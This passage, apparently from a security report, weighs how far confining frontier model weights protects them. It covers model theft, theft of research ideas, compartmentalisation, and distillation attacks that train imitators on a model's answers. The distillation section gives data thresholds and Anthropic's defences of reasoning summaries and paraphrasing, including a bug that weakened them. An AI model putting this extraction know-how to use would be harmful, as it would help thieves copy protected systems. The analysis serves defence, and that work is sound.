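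Confining a model protects more when that model is far ahead of the best one outside confinement. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. A thief who can't reach Model 2 could instead steal Mythos 5, whose weights also run the publicly available Fable 5. Guarding Model 2 closely would deny the thief only the difference between Model 2 and Mythos 5. To deny more, Anthropic would have to confine Mythos 5 as well and accept the loss of capacity and customers.

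A developer can also withhold a model temporarily. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release until it had the safeguards for Fable 5, and then offered the same weights to the public. Even a temporary delay helps. If closed models are less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones, keeping a new model at one site for its first six months covers at least half of the period in which a stolen copy would be better than anything the thief could download.

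Internal use may also spread some of Model 2's abilities to other models that are trained on data it produces, and Anthropic may later run those models in many places. This is a deliberate form of distillation.

### What fewer copies would not protect

Even if a developer kept only one copy of its weights and guarded it perfectly, the research behind them could still be stolen. RAND notes in its 2026 study of research ideas that developers can centralise weights on secure servers but can't do the same with ideas, which exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal an idea. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent this, because the important part of a new training method may be only a few lines of code.

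The main protection is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the research information their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the lower levels of protection to build on ordinary company controls and the higher ones to substantially restrict normal research practices. Researchers make progress partly by hearing about each other's work, so compartmentalisation may hinder them more than restricting access to weights, which most of them don't need for much of the day. RAND considers the problem manageable and thinks most frontier developers may already take many of the basic steps.

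Thieves can also learn a model's abilities from its answers, a method called distillation. The NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) warned about it in September 2026. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case it describes that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was an illicit distillation attempt.

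Distillation needs far less data than stealing weights. Anthropic's threshold for a successful attack starts at about 10,000 transcripts, which at 50 kilobytes each come to 500 megabytes, or one four-thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte model. The transcripts leave the data centre as ordinary answers to customers, so reducing the number of copies of the weights would not affect distillation unless it also reduced the number of customers. The distilled model is usually weaker than the original, and the attacker has to pay to train it.

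Anthropic defends against imitation by making its models' answers less useful for training. According to ai.rud.is, it gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to paraphrase much of what the main model writes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the altered transcripts. The measures clearly reduced the benefit to an imitator in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

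A bug made the paraphrasing less effective on one of the services offering Fable 5 for a few days after its launch. Each additional service through which a developer sells a model is another place where this defence can fail, even if all the services use the same copy of the weights. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.
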